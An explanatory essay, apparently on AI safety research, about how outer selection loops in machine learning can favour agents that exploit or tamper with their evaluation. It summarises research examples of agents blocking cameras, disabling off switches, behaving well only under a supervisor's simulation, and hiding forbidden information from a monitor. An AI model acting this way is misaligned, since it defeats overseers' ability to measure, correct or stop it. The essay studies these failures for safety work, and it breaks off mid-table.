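# Which level of a nested optimization process learns to exploit its own evaluation

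## Nested optimization and the exploitation of an evaluation

Nested optimization means running one search procedure inside another. In machine learning, the inner procedure usually trains a single model by adjusting its numerical weights in small steps. The outer procedure compares the trained models and selects which models or settings to keep. Engineers add the outer search to choose what training doesn't set, such as how fast a model learns or what it is rewarded for. Both procedures optimize a score, and a score can rise for reasons its designers didn't intend. Either procedure could therefore learn to exploit its evaluation, and a safeguard at one level may not protect the other.

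Suppose the owner of a news recommender scores it on how accurately it predicts what each visitor will click. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, point out that such a system can score well either by predicting better or by changing its visitors until they are easier to predict. Inflammatory articles may drive moderate readers away, which leaves a more uniform audience, and steady exposure to one topic may narrow what a given reader likes. If the owner wants only better predictions and so trains the model on the current click alone, the model gets no reward for making tomorrow's audience more uniform.

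Suppose the owner trains twenty of these recommenders side by side, each with its own visitors, and periodically overwrites the least accurate with copies of the most accurate. One of them may be highly accurate because it accidentally narrowed its audience. Whether the copying builds up this behavior, which the training never rewarded, depends on how the twenty differed, how much of the difference survives copying, and whose score the narrowing raised.

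### Inner loop, outer loop and interval

Krueger and colleagues call each run of ordinary learning an inner loop. The outer loop adjusts how learning continues, using the results of inner loops as data. The interval is the number of inner-loop steps between two outer-loop steps. For the recommender, the inner loop adjusts one model's weights after each click, the outer loop is the owner's periodic comparison, and the interval is the number of clicks between comparisons. Yesterday's article affects today's audience, which is too late to count in the one-click training but before the owner's next comparison.

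Each loop has its own measured score, the number on which it selects, and neither number need match the performance that the designers want. A deployed system at YouTube shows the two scores written out. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Recommendation System*, describe a lower level that trains a video-ranking model and an upper level that searches over its configuration:

θ(Φ) = the weights θ that minimize L(D; θ, Φ)

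best Φ = the configuration Φ that maximizes M(θ(Φ)), within limits on cost

Here D is the log of past user behavior, L is a proxy loss that gradient descent can minimize, and Φ covers the optimizer, the architecture and the reward definition. M stands for business metrics that the company can measure only after releasing the model to real users. Language-model agents do the upper-level search, and one reward function they wrote raised the main metric for its part of the site by 0.17%.

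There can also be more than two nested loops. In the YouTube system, one agent screens candidates on logged data, and another decides which go into live experiments. *RecHarness* (2026), a paper on a similar system, calls the screening the "inner loop". But the screening compares trained models, so in the terms used here it is an outer loop, with gradient descent inside it and the live experiments around it.

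### What an outer loop passes on

The most useful distinction between outer loops is what they carry from one round to the next. Hyperparameter search, which tunes training settings such as the learning rate, carries very little. Random search draws many combinations of settings, trains a model with each and keeps the best. Bayesian optimization fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next combination. In both methods, the next run normally starts from fresh weights, so a behavior that one recommender learned by chance is lost unless the same settings would produce it again. The owner may still release the winning model, in which case selection acts on weights once, at the end.

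Population-based training (PBT) copies weights throughout. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, train a population in parallel and repeat three steps:

1. Evaluate. Each learner trains for one interval and receives a score. In their reinforcement learning experiments, where agents learn by trial and error from rewards, the interval ran from one to ten million steps and the score was the average reward over the last ten episodes.
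2. Copy. A learner in the bottom 20% of the ranking takes over the weights and settings of a learner drawn at random from the top 20%.
3. Perturb. The algorithm multiplies each copied setting by 1.2 or 0.8, chosen at random. The weights stay as they were, and training resumes.

Jaderberg and colleagues call the copying step "exploit", a term unrelated here to exploiting an evaluation. They also tried other rules for choosing which learner to copy. Krueger and colleagues' version perturbs the settings of every learner, including those that did not copy another.

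The first step can use a score that the inner loop never optimizes. For machine translation, the population competed on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations and which gradient descent usually cannot optimize directly. A toy problem in the same paper shows how much copying can add. The score is 1.2 − (θ₀² + θ₁²), which is highest when both coordinates are zero. One worker's training objective counts only θ₀ and the other's counts only θ₁. Starting at (0.9, 0.9) without copying, each worker fixes one coordinate and ends at a score of about 0.4. If the weaker worker copies the stronger one's position every four steps and slightly perturbs its own direction of update, the pair reaches the maximum, and most of the gain comes from the copying. An outer loop can therefore reach a point that neither training objective leads to by itself. However, each coordinate had a worker whose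 training improved it, so the toy problem doesn't show what happens with a behavior that no inner loop rewards.

Copying an agent's weights also passes on what it gained by luck. Jaderberg and colleagues noticed that agents which had been lucky in their exploration spread quickly through the population. In *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training*, Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues (2025) found that copying weights in this way could greatly improve a population's performance even with no tuning of settings. Heritability, a term from evolutionary biology, is how faithfully a copy reproduces the trait that earned the score, and it matters for any prediction about what selection will do.

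Doulazmi and colleagues also studied the interval between comparisons, which earlier work on PBT had mostly left alone. Short intervals make selection greedy. Lowering the learning rate, for example, often brings a quick gain but leaves less room for later discoveries, so frequent comparisons favor learners that settle early. Over long runs, PBT can fall behind random search. To counter this, they split the population into groups with different intervals, the longest fifty times the shortest. An exploit that raises the score only after long training would presumably face the same obstacle as a better learning rate whose gains appear slowly.

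Other outer loops change the learning process itself. In meta-gradient methods, the outer loop works out by calculus how a small change in the training rule would have changed later performance. Xu, van Hasselt and Silver (2018), in *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, write the inner update as θ′ = θ + f(τ, θ, η), where τ is a stretch of experience and η holds adjustable quantities inside the rule. They measure the updated weights on fresh experience with an outer objective J′ and apply the chain rule:

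∂J′/∂η = (∂J′/∂θ′) · (dθ′/dη)

One of the quantities in η is the discount factor, which sets how much future rewards count. When it is zero, the agent is myopic and learns only from the current step's reward. A designer who relies on myopia to keep a recommender from investing in its future audience would therefore want to know whether an outer loop can raise the discount factor. Xu and colleagues remark that the outer objective could even cover a longer horizon than the original problem, perhaps many episodes. Whether the discount factor rises can depend on how the outer objective estimates value. In a small test environment in *Debiasing Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning by Learning the Outer Value Function* (2022), standard meta-gradients lowered the discount factor and made the agents myopic, because the outer objective used the inner loop's own short-sighted value estimates. With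 a separately learned outer estimate, the agents raised the discount factor and solved the task.

A more radical design, in *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025), replaces the hand-written rule with a neural network. The network defines the loss from which a large population of agents learns, and is itself improved by meta-gradient. Once finished, it can train new agents in unfamiliar environments without reusing the weights of the agents that helped to shape it.

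Reward search carries reward functions from one round to the next. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) uses Singh, Lewis and Barto's distinction between the reward, which the agent learns to maximize, and the fitness, by which the designer judges the trained agent. The search looks for the reward R that maximizes the expected value of F(A(R)), where A trains an agent on R and F scores the result. The paper describes one round of Eureka, a method in which a language model writes reward functions as code. The model wrote eight functions for a robot that had to press a button. Eureka trained a separate policy (a rule for choosing actions) on each function for a million steps, and the policies' success rates ranged from 0% to 89%. It kept the best function and gave the language model statistics from the training run, which the model used to write a revision. *R^2E* (2026) instead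 keeps the two best functions as parents and has a language model recombine and mutate them.

Evolutionary program search does the same with code in general. It keeps programs that score well, has a language model or a mutation rule alter them, and scores the new versions. Wang and colleagues cite AlphaEvolve, one such system, which edits source code directly. Such a search may include no training, in which case the inner loop is just a run of the program.

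People also act as an outer loop. Developers train several models, or save several checkpoints (copies of the weights) from one run, then look at the results and choose one to release or train further. The chosen weights carry over, as do the developers' conclusions about how to train the next model. People still have this role in automated systems. At YouTube, engineers supply the initial research idea and review the final metrics. In the search-ranking system described in *MLE Agents* (2026), language-model agents run the offline experiments, while people design the objective, redirect the search when needed, review the final model and control the live test.

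### Noise, flaws and tampering

A search can raise its score without improving the intended performance by fitting noise. Any score from finite data depends partly on luck, and the best of many scores probably benefited from more luck than most. In *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025) measure the resulting loss as the true error of the setting that currently scores best, minus the lowest true error among all the settings that have scored best at some point in the search. They reanalyzed several large collections of tuning runs, excluding runs in which tuning never helped noticeably. They found no such loss in about 60% of the remaining runs, but in about 10% the search ended with a setting worse than the default or the first one tried. Similarly, a recommender might win a comparison because its visitors were unusually predictable that afternoon,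 and a test on a second afternoon would probably reveal this.

Repeating a test does not help when the test itself has a flaw. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports a case from HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for simulated humanoid robots. Of 67 trained policies, nine earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward for walking or crawling, and human raters judged all nine unnatural. The only raters were two of the paper's authors, but a further check did not rely on their judgment. Scripted policies that hopped backward or rocked in place earned comparable rewards. Similarly, if the recommender's test data were full of automated traffic that always clicks the top headline, a model that predicts "top headline" for everybody would score well each time without altering anything.

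Tampering raises the score by changing how the score is produced. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) limit the term to inappropriate influence on the process that produces the reward, and exclude "gaming" an unchanged reward function. Editing the click log would clearly be tampering. Changing the visitors is a less obvious case, but it also changes the data used to compute the score. Everitt and colleagues count a similar case as tampering, in which social media algorithms meant to serve useful content instead sway users' emotions to collect more likes, as some have hypothesized they do. Influencing the data is not always bad, however. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a collision warning that helps drivers avoid the crash it predicted.

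For predictive systems there is a formula that separates the honest part of the score from the rest. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, write D(θ) for the data that arise once model θ is in use, and φ for the model in use before it. The error of θ after release is then

Risk(θ, D(θ)) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + ( Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ)) )

The term before the plus sign is the error on visitors as the old model left them, and reducing it is called learning. The difference in parentheses is the change in error that the new model causes by changing the visitors, and reducing that is called steering. Ordinary retraining fits each new model to the data its predecessor produced, so it targets only the learning term. If the loss is well behaved and the visitors respond mildly enough, repeated retraining converges to a stable model, meaning that no other model would do better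 on the data it generates. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this result to a broad class of algorithms that learn continually from incoming data. A stable model may not have the lowest error after release, because another model might steer its visitors toward more predictable behavior.

An owner who ranks recommenders by their accuracy in use counts gains from steering users as well as gains from learning about them. *Performative Power* (2022) notes that the distinction between learning and steering applies to objectives in general, so it should also apply to YouTube's live metrics. Wang and colleagues do not separate their gains into learning and steering.

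### Incentives and indifference

Krueger and colleagues distinguish what a learner could gain from what it will learn. An incentive for a behavior is present if the behavior would raise performance. It is revealed to a learner if, given enough capacity and training, the learner would learn to perform the behavior more often than chance; otherwise, it is hidden. A learner pursues the incentive if it performs the behavior. In supervised learning, for example, fitting the test set would raise a model's test score, so the incentive is present, but engineers hide it by keeping the test set out of training.

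In the recommender, an incentive to drive readers away exists whenever some kinds of reader are easier to predict than others. Training on the current click is meant to hide it. An outer loop that compares accuracy over many clicks might reveal it again, but even then the population might not pursue it, perhaps because it is too hard to learn which articles drive people off. A learner may also fail to pursue a revealed incentive because of weak capacity, short training or bad luck, so the absence of the behavior is weak evidence that the incentive is hidden. Krueger and colleagues therefore built very simple environments in which any revealed incentive should show up in behavior. They also warn that hiding an incentive does not forbid the behavior, which can still occur by accident and be copied by an outer loop that copies weights.

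An indifferent agent is one whose own training objective gives it no reason to seek or avoid influence over its evaluation. Everitt and colleagues give a precise definition of a reason to seek influence: an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event increases the reward it observes. Tampering is not such a goal if no causal path runs from the agent's actions through the tampering to the reward it optimizes. This argument applies to the inner loop, where a single agent has a stated objective. By this test, the one-click recommender has no instrumental goal to influence tomorrow's audience. The owner's rule for overwriting weak recommenders with strong ones is neither an action of the agent nor a reward to it, so the argument does not settle what effects that rule has.

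## What proofs of indifference cover

Researchers have designed several kinds of agent that have no reason to influence their own evaluation. If an outer loop makes these agents compete on an observed score, this protection may or may not survive, depending on which premise of the supporting proof the competition breaks.

### Optimizing the current reward function

In a causal influence diagram, squares are decisions, diamonds are the quantities that an agent maximizes, circles are everything else, and solid arrows show causal influence. Everitt and colleagues use one to study an agent that can change the program that computes its reward. For three time steps, the nodes are:

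- S₁, S₂ and S₃ (circles), the states of the environment. Each depends on the previous state and the previous action.
- A₁ and A₂ (squares), the agent's actions.
- Θ₁, Θ₂ and Θ₃ (circles), the settings of the reward program at each step. Θ₂ depends on Θ₁, S₁ and A₁, because the agent may alter the program or avoid a correction to it.
- Θ\* (circle), the reward function that the designers intend. It also has an arrow to Θ₂ and Θ₃, because a user may correct the program.
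- R₁, R₂ and R₃ (diamonds), the rewards. Each depends on the state and the program's settings at that step.

In the diagram, any instrumental goal must lie on a path of arrows from an action to a reward. On the path A₁ → S₂ → R₂, the agent gets reward by changing the state of the world, as intended. The path A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂ runs through the reward program, so the agent may get more reward by tampering with it. The diagram can rule out an incentive but can't show that one exists, because an arrow means only that one node may affect another, and in a given environment it may have no effect.

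The remedy is to have the agent judge all future states by its current reward function. At time k it maximizes the sum of R(S_t; Θ_k) over future steps t, whereas a standard agent maximizes the sum of R(S_t; Θ_t). Θ₂ then no longer directly affects the rewards that the first action is chosen to maximize. It can still affect them indirectly, through the path A₁ → Θ₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R₃, because the agent will choose its next action using whatever reward function it has by then. An agent that plans for this has a reason to protect its current reward function, even from its user's corrections. If the agent instead plans as though its current function will govern all its later actions, Everitt and colleagues show that it has no instrumental goal to influence the reward function, provided that the function affects the world only through the agent's actions and scores states without regard to its own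 later settings.

The difference appears in a small grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the program initially rewards rocks. Visiting the user corrects this. Two floor tiles switch the rewards for rocks and for diamonds between −1 and +1. An optimal standard agent sets both rewards to +1 and collects everything. An agent that protects its current reward function avoids the user and gathers rocks. An agent that ignores future changes to its reward function gathers diamonds, as intended.

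Suppose a developer trains twenty agents of this last kind and copies those with the highest logged reward. The logged reward is R(S_t; Θ_t), computed with the program's settings at the time. An agent that accidentally stepped on a tile and left both settings at +1 would then gather rocks as well as diamonds, and would log more reward than the other agents. The proof assumes that only the rewards in the agent's own diagram shape its policy. But copying also shapes the policy, and it selects agents by logged reward, which still depends on Θ₂ and Θ₃.

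The result covers tampering with the reward program but not with its inputs. An agent could also tamper by blocking a camera that supplies the program's data, which Everitt and colleagues treat separately.

### Compensation and counterfactual rewards

Compensatory indifference gives an agent extra reward to make up for whatever reward it would lose through a change. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, describe a family of methods for controlling agents through simple changes to their rewards. One aim is a seamless transition, in which designers can replace an agent's reward function and the agent has no reason beforehand to care. If the agent expects a total reward of 10 without the change and 2 after it, an extra reward of 8 at the moment of the change means the agent gains nothing by hastening or preventing it.

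*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) applies the rule to shutdown, giving the agent the reward it estimates it would have received had it kept running. In a naive version, this compensating reward equals what the agent expects once it has reached a state where someone can press the shutdown button. The agent may still gain by avoiding those states or by turning itself into an agent without a button. A proposed repair sets the compensating reward to the expected reward if the agent avoids shutdown.

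Armstrong and O'Rourke also describe counterfactual rewards, using the example of a robot at a concert. The robot gives wristbands at the door to guests who are old enough to drink, and later it serves drinks. A guest's appearance correctly indicates whether they are old enough two times out of three, and people check 1% of guests and penalize the robot for mistakes. The robot earns +1 for serving someone with a wristband and −1 for serving someone without one. Giving a wristband to a guest who looks too young is therefore worth about 0.99 in expected reward, and withholding it is worth 0, so the robot gives everyone a wristband. The remedy is to base the reward for serving on whether the guest *would* have had a wristband if the robot had checked every identity card. The robot's actions cannot change that, so it has no reason to manipulate the wristbands.

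These methods adjust the agent's own reward, and Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the agent knows the true model of its world. If it doesn't, they require the designers to apply the method within the agent's own model. An outer loop selects agents by their results. If its score leaves out the compensation, agents that happen to avoid shutdown will score higher. If its score includes the compensation, agents that overestimate their prospects will receive more of it. Similarly, a venue that keeps whichever robot sold the most drinks to guests with wristbands restores the original problem, because the winning robot may just be a poor judge of age.

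### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, show that freezing the reward function is one case of a more general technique. They call a part of the environment delicate if designers cannot easily specify a reward for it and deliberate influence can easily do harm. A reader's political views may be delicate, and so may the program that computes a reward. The technique trains an agent on the effect that its actions have on reward by every route except through the delicate part. The objective for an action a is

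U(π, a, Z_ā)

which is the total reward if the agent takes a and then follows policy π, while the delicate state Z develops as it would have after a default action ā.

Their Proposition 1 shows that this objective gives the agent no incentive to control Z. The proof deletes every arrow into Z from the agent's actions and the rest of the environment. No directed path then leads from an action to Z, so none leads from an action through Z to a reward.

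The agent may still change Z as a side effect. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt therefore add a condition, stability, which means that actions not aimed at Z are unlikely to do harm. They compare a stable Z to a puzzle box that opens easily under the right pressure but stays shut if someone fumbles with it. Outer selection threatens this condition. Harmful side effects may be unlikely for any one agent, but an outer loop that tries many agents and keeps the highest scorers will keep the few whose accidental changes to Z raised their scores.

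In one example, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path yields a reward of 1. A short path yields 10, but a person stands in the way, and the agent can push them into a river. A standard agent pushes the person and gets 10. An agent whose objective holds the person's position fixed takes the long path and gets 1. But if this second agent acts at random 10% of the time, it sometimes pushes the person by accident and then deliberately takes the short path. Its average reward rises to 1.43, while its score on a corrected reward, which subtracts 11 for pushing, falls from 1 to 0.9. An outer loop that tuned the rate of random actions by observed reward would therefore select the agent that sometimes acts at random over the one that never does, though neither has any incentive to push.

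### Decoupled approval

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, start from the assumption that an agent can corrupt any feedback it receives. In each state s, their agent draws two actions independently from its policy π. It carries out one of them, a, and asks a supervisor about the other, k. The supervisor's approval, δ(s, k), takes long-term consequences into account, so the agent needs to optimize only the current step. What reaches the agent is the approval plus an offset c, which depends on the state that a led to. Pressing a button might, for instance, add points to every answer. Training then changes the policy in proportion to

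(δ(s, k) + c) · ∇ log π(k | s)

where the gradient ∇ is the direction that makes k more likely. Because a and k are independent, the offset contributes E[c] · E[∇ log π(k | s)] on average. The second factor is always zero, since probabilities sum to one and making some actions likelier makes others less likely. The average update is therefore the same as with uncorrupted approval. In ordinary training, by contrast, a and k are the same action. The offset arrives together with the action that caused it, and training reinforces the tampering.

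The proof requires the offset to be the same for every question the agent could have asked. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that many realistic forms of corruption violate this condition. They also assume a supervisor who knows the environment well enough to approve the right actions, though the supervisor does not have to recognize tampering.

The offset cancels in the gradient but still affects how agents rank. An agent's average recorded approval is E[δ] + E[c], so an outer loop that ranks agents by this number counts the offset in full. Suppose one agent has a true average approval of 0.8 and never presses the button. Another has a true average of 0.5 but presses the button on a tenth of its steps, gaining 5 points each time, so its recorded average is 1.0. The outer loop would copy the second agent, even though training did not push it toward pressing the button.

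### Myopia and MONA

A myopic agent gains nothing by preparing an exploit for later, but an outer loop that sums rewards over a whole interval includes the later gains. Krueger and colleagues therefore tested myopic learners under population-based training (PBT).

Pure myopia also prevents an agent from learning useful plans. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) address this in *MONA* with myopic optimization and non-myopic approval. The agent maximizes r^I + r^A, where r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer must make this estimate without observing where the action leads. Their Theorem 3.1 establishes that the agent has an incentive to control the state and rewards of the current step but not those of any later step. Its actions can still affect later rewards, but it no longer maximizes those rewards.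 The agent can still gain from a single-step exploit, such as misleading the overseer about the current action.

They tested sensor tampering in a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, so the designers expect one box per episode. But the agent can first push a box in front of the camera and then put both boxes into the hole. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports the final rates from the released data for agents with neural-network policies:

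| Training | Blocks the camera and scores twice | Pushes in one box, as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA | 0.0% | 99.9% |

The overseer here was ideal because its approval came from a policy that already did the task properly. Heath also tried using approval from a simple learned classifier. The best agent trained this way never exploited the camera, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and an agent that mostly fails has little opportunity to cheat.

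In another test, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues started from a policy that always blocked the camera, and MONA unlearned the behavior, which goes beyond indifference. Myopic training without approval does not discourage a harmless-looking action that leads to reward later, so an exploit that an agent copied from another could persist. With good approval, training works against the exploit, which would tend to fade between rounds of copying. Whether it survives then depends on how strong the outer selection is.

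Farquhar, Varma and colleagues concede they cannot prove that myopic agents avoid multi-step exploits. An agent might carry out the first part of an exploit by accident and then need only a few steps to profit from it. They consider this much less dangerous than optimizing for exploits, since long exploits that look good are hard to find by chance. An outer loop that copies the highest-scoring agents weakens this argument, because it selects for exploits that agents find by accident.

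An outer loop could also undo the myopia. Developers choose the optimization horizon, which is the number of steps over which the agent adds up rewards. In the camera grid, longer horizons made tampering more likely, and tampering earns almost twice the intended reward. A hyperparameter search that varied the horizon and ranked the results by observed reward would therefore tend to select a horizon long enough for tampering.

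The paper contains a small example of such a ranking. For the neural-network agents, it plots the best of three training runs by observed reward. Two of the three ordinary runs learned to block the camera, and the third earned much less because it did not. Choosing by observed reward therefore meant choosing a run that tampered, although here the choice only determined which curve to print.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues also found that tampering can return if approval depends on outcomes. In a simulated loan office, a language model summarized each application and then made a decision using only its summary. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality, which by construction predicted the correct decision. MONA agents did not use nationality when an overseer based approval only on the summary. When approval was instead based on the decision a frozen model reached after finishing the task,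 the agents learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone. An outer loop that selects agents by their outcomes would reintroduce the same information about outcomes.

### Learners that ignore interventions and searches that do not

The result that bears most directly on nested loops concerns how a learning process uses its data. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, ask what agents learn when a supervisor, or a fault, sometimes replaces the action they chose. A standard Markov decision process consists of states, actions, transition probabilities, a reward function R and a discount factor γ. Their modified-action Markov decision process adds one element:

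P_A(a | π, s) = the probability that action a takes place in state s when the agent's policy is π

In the standard case, P_A is the probability that π gives to a. But P_A can depend on the whole policy, so it can represent a supervisor who examines an agent's policy and blocks it if something looks wrong.

Proposition 1 concerns reward maximization, which means choosing the policy with the highest expected total of the rewards actually received. A policy achieves this if and only if it is optimal in the process *with* the modification. This follows immediately because the objective and the definition of optimality are the same expression. Evolution strategies and genetic algorithms have this form, as does every other black-box search that tries policies and favors those with higher totals. Such a search favors policies that evade or deceive the supervisor whenever doing so increases total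 reward.

Proposition 2 concerns learners that solve the Bellman optimality equation, such as Q-learning:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · E[ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ]

Q(s, a) is the estimated value of taking action a in state s, s′ is the next state, and the policy takes the action with the highest value. The equation uses the value of the best next action, even if a supervisor would block that action. P_A does not appear in the equation, which is identical to the one for the unmodified process. Its solution therefore gives the optimal policy for that process, and the agent behaves as though nobody will ever intervene.

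Proposition 3 extends this to one version of Sarsa, a method that updates its values using a next action a′ drawn from the agent's policy. If actions can be changed before they reach the environment, a′ can mean either the action the policy chose or the action that took place. Virtual Sarsa uses the action the policy chose. P_A is again absent from its equation, and by a standard theorem a policy that always takes the best action by its own values is optimal, so Virtual Sarsa also ignores interventions. Empirical Sarsa uses the action that took place. Its values reflect future interventions, but it chooses the current action as if that action will not be changed. It has an incentive to move to states with less supervision, but no incentive to disguise its policy. Its equations may have no solution, but if one exists and training explores enough, the algorithm converges.

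Langlois and Everitt tested these predictions in an environment where an agent chooses to do a task in a simulation or in reality, and 10% of the time gets the opposite of its choice. Completing the task earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality. Exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 more in either place. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor simulates its policy. If the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent loses 3. Each learning method settled on the policy shown below in all 100 of its runs. The last column is calculated from the payoffs.

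| Learner | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Expected reward per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes the task | Exploits | 2.7 |

An agent that always completed the task honestly and chose reality would earn a reward of 1.8. Evolution strategies earn more by behaving well in simulation and exploiting the flaw in reality. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa are preferable despite their low rewards, because they make the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

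The algorithms split the same way in two other environments. In one, an agent could disable an off switch that might stop it before it reached its goal. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies learned to disable the switch, while Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left it alone. In the other, an agent could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its actions became random. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa drank it, and the other two did not. Ignoring modifications is therefore useful when a supervisor makes them, but harmful when they damage the agent.

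An outer loop that ranks agents by the reward they received has the objective in Proposition 1, whatever learning rule runs inside it. Given the four finished agents in the table, it would keep the one that deceives the supervisor and rank the two that ignore supervision last. Langlois and Everitt study each learner on its own, so applying their result to nested loops is an inference, and it has two limits.

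Proposition 1 describes the best possible policy, and a population of twenty agents may never come close to it. The outer loop also needs agents that behave differently, so that it has something to select. Q-learning provably converges to the same values in every run if it tries every action in every state infinitely often, so an outer loop that only tuned the learning rate of fully trained Q-learners would find no differences in behavior. Differences can come from unfinished training, from neural networks, which this convergence proof does not cover, or from letting the outer loop change the learning rule. If the outer loop could choose between Q-learning and empirical Sarsa in the environment above, it would replace Q-learning, which ignores supervision, with Sarsa and gain 3.2 per episode.

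### Giving the outer loop a safe criterion

A proof that training on one objective gives an agent no incentive to tamper still holds when a developer later selects agents on a different objective. The guarantee remains useful under that selection, because any tampering the outer loop selects for must have arisen by accident or as a side effect. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues note that gradient descent generally needs less data than evolutionary selection, so removing the incentive from the inner loop probably removes the faster route to an exploit.

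Designers can also protect the outer loop directly, as Farquhar, Carey and Everitt did in an experiment. They used Krueger and colleagues' simulation of news recommenders, with ten types of reader, ten types of article and twenty copies of the environment. PBT compared the recommenders every ten steps. The researchers treated readers' preferences as delicate and changed the score PBT used. One version measured how well each recommender would have done if its readers still had their original preferences. Another version used the preferences readers would have developed under random recommendations.

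Over 100 repetitions, readers' preferences drifted less with the safe score than under ordinary PBT. Accuracy did not drop noticeably, and training took less than 15% longer. The safe score removed the outer loop's reward for changing readers, but some drift remained because readers in this simulation grow more interested in whatever they see, and even random recommendations change them.

The other methods suggest similar criteria. A developer could score all agents with one stored copy of the reward function that no agent can reach. With decoupled approval, a supervisor could judge the actions that two agents propose in the same situation, so that any offset applies to both and cancels. For MONA, the developer could rank agents on tests that they cannot influence. In one MONA experiment, a language model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Agents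 trained the ordinary way received more observed reward because they wrote tests that were too easy, but the MONA agents' code did better on separate, high-quality tests. A developer who ranked agents on those separate tests would have kept the MONA agents.

Neither paper treats selection among trained agents as a general problem. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt include PBT because the simulation they borrowed uses it. They list finding the right causal graph, estimating effects, observing mental states and deciding what is delicate as open difficulties. They do mention that a performance measure used by another agent could be a delicate state. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues say only that they chose hyperparameters so that both methods worked and did not tune them to a specific quantity. They advise developers to keep each step small enough for an overseer to evaluate accurately, which is a reason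 not to let an automatic search on reward choose such settings.

To use a safe criterion, designers need a simulation or further assumptions about how the delicate state would have developed, because experiments alone generally cannot reveal path-specific effects over several steps. They must also accept candidates with lower observed scores. For example, the agent that walks the long way earns 1, while its rival earns 10. Finally, they must apply the criterion to every choice that depends on a score, including the exploration rate, the horizon and which training run to keep.

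## Multilevel selection theory applied to a nested search

Evolutionary biologists study populations in which individuals compete within groups and the groups compete with each other. Multilevel selection theory separates the effects of these two levels of selection using an identity that George Price published in 1970 and later generalized. The identity holds for any process that turns one collection of things into another, including an outer loop that turns one population of learners into the next. It can therefore separate the change that an indifferent inner loop removes from the change that it leaves.

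### The Price equation

Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, derives the equation from a few definitions. For a population of learners they are:

- q, the share of the population that one learner makes up. With twenty learners, q is 0.05 for each.
- z, the trait of interest. Here z is 1 if the learner tampers with its evaluation and 0 if it doesn't, so the average of z is the share of learners that tamper.
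- w, the learner's fitness, which is the share of the next population that descends from it, divided by q. A learner that leaves two copies in a population of constant size has w = 2. The average of w is always 1, because the new shares also add up to one.
- Δz, the average trait of the learner's descendants minus the learner's own trait.

If E is the average over the old population, the average trait in the new population is E(w(z + Δz)). Subtracting the old average gives

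change in average z = E(wz) − E(z) + E(wΔz)

Since the average of w is 1, E(z) is the same as E(w)E(z), and E(wz) − E(w)E(z) is by definition the covariance of w and z. Therefore

change in average z = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

Gardner calls the covariance "selection" and the other term "transmission". Suppose one of twenty learners tampers and leaves two copies. The covariance is 0.05 × 2 − 0.05 = 0.05, so selection raises the share of tamperers from 5% to 10%. If further training then stops one of the two copies from tampering, Δz is −0.5 and the transmission term is 0.05 × 2 × (−0.5) = −0.05. The two terms cancel, and the share stays at 5%.

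### Selection inside the transmission term

The transmission term covers everything that changes a learner between two comparisons, including selection at a lower level. Biologists bring this out by applying the equation twice. Let W be the average fitness in a group and Z the average trait. Across groups,

change in average z = Cov(W, Z) + E(WΔZ)

Each group is itself a population, so the same equation describes the change inside it:

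WΔZ = Cov_g(w, z) + E_g(wΔz)

The subscript g means that the covariance and average are over the members of one group. Substituting the second line into the first splits the total change into selection between groups, selection within groups, and change that involves no selection at either level.

Gradient descent adjusts a single set of weights and has no members to choose among. The evolutionary biologist Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, extends the equation to this case. A covariance between fitness and a trait equals the slope of fitness on the trait multiplied by the trait's variance. As the members of a population become more alike, the slope approaches an ordinary gradient, and the learning algorithm's own scaling takes the place of the variance. The result is a general formula for one step of learning:

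Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

Here θ stands for the weights, f is the slope of performance, and M determines how far a given slope moves the weights. The term b collects other systematic changes, such as momentum, and ξ is noise. Frank shows that natural selection, stochastic gradient descent, Newton's method and the popular optimizer Adam all fit this form. For two levels, and leaving out noise, the formula becomes

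Δθ̄ = M_B f_B + b_B + E(M_g f_g + b_g)

where θ̄ is the population's average, B marks differences between groups and g marks changes within one. The terms correspond to a nested search as follows.

| Term | In biology | In a nested search |
|---|---|---|
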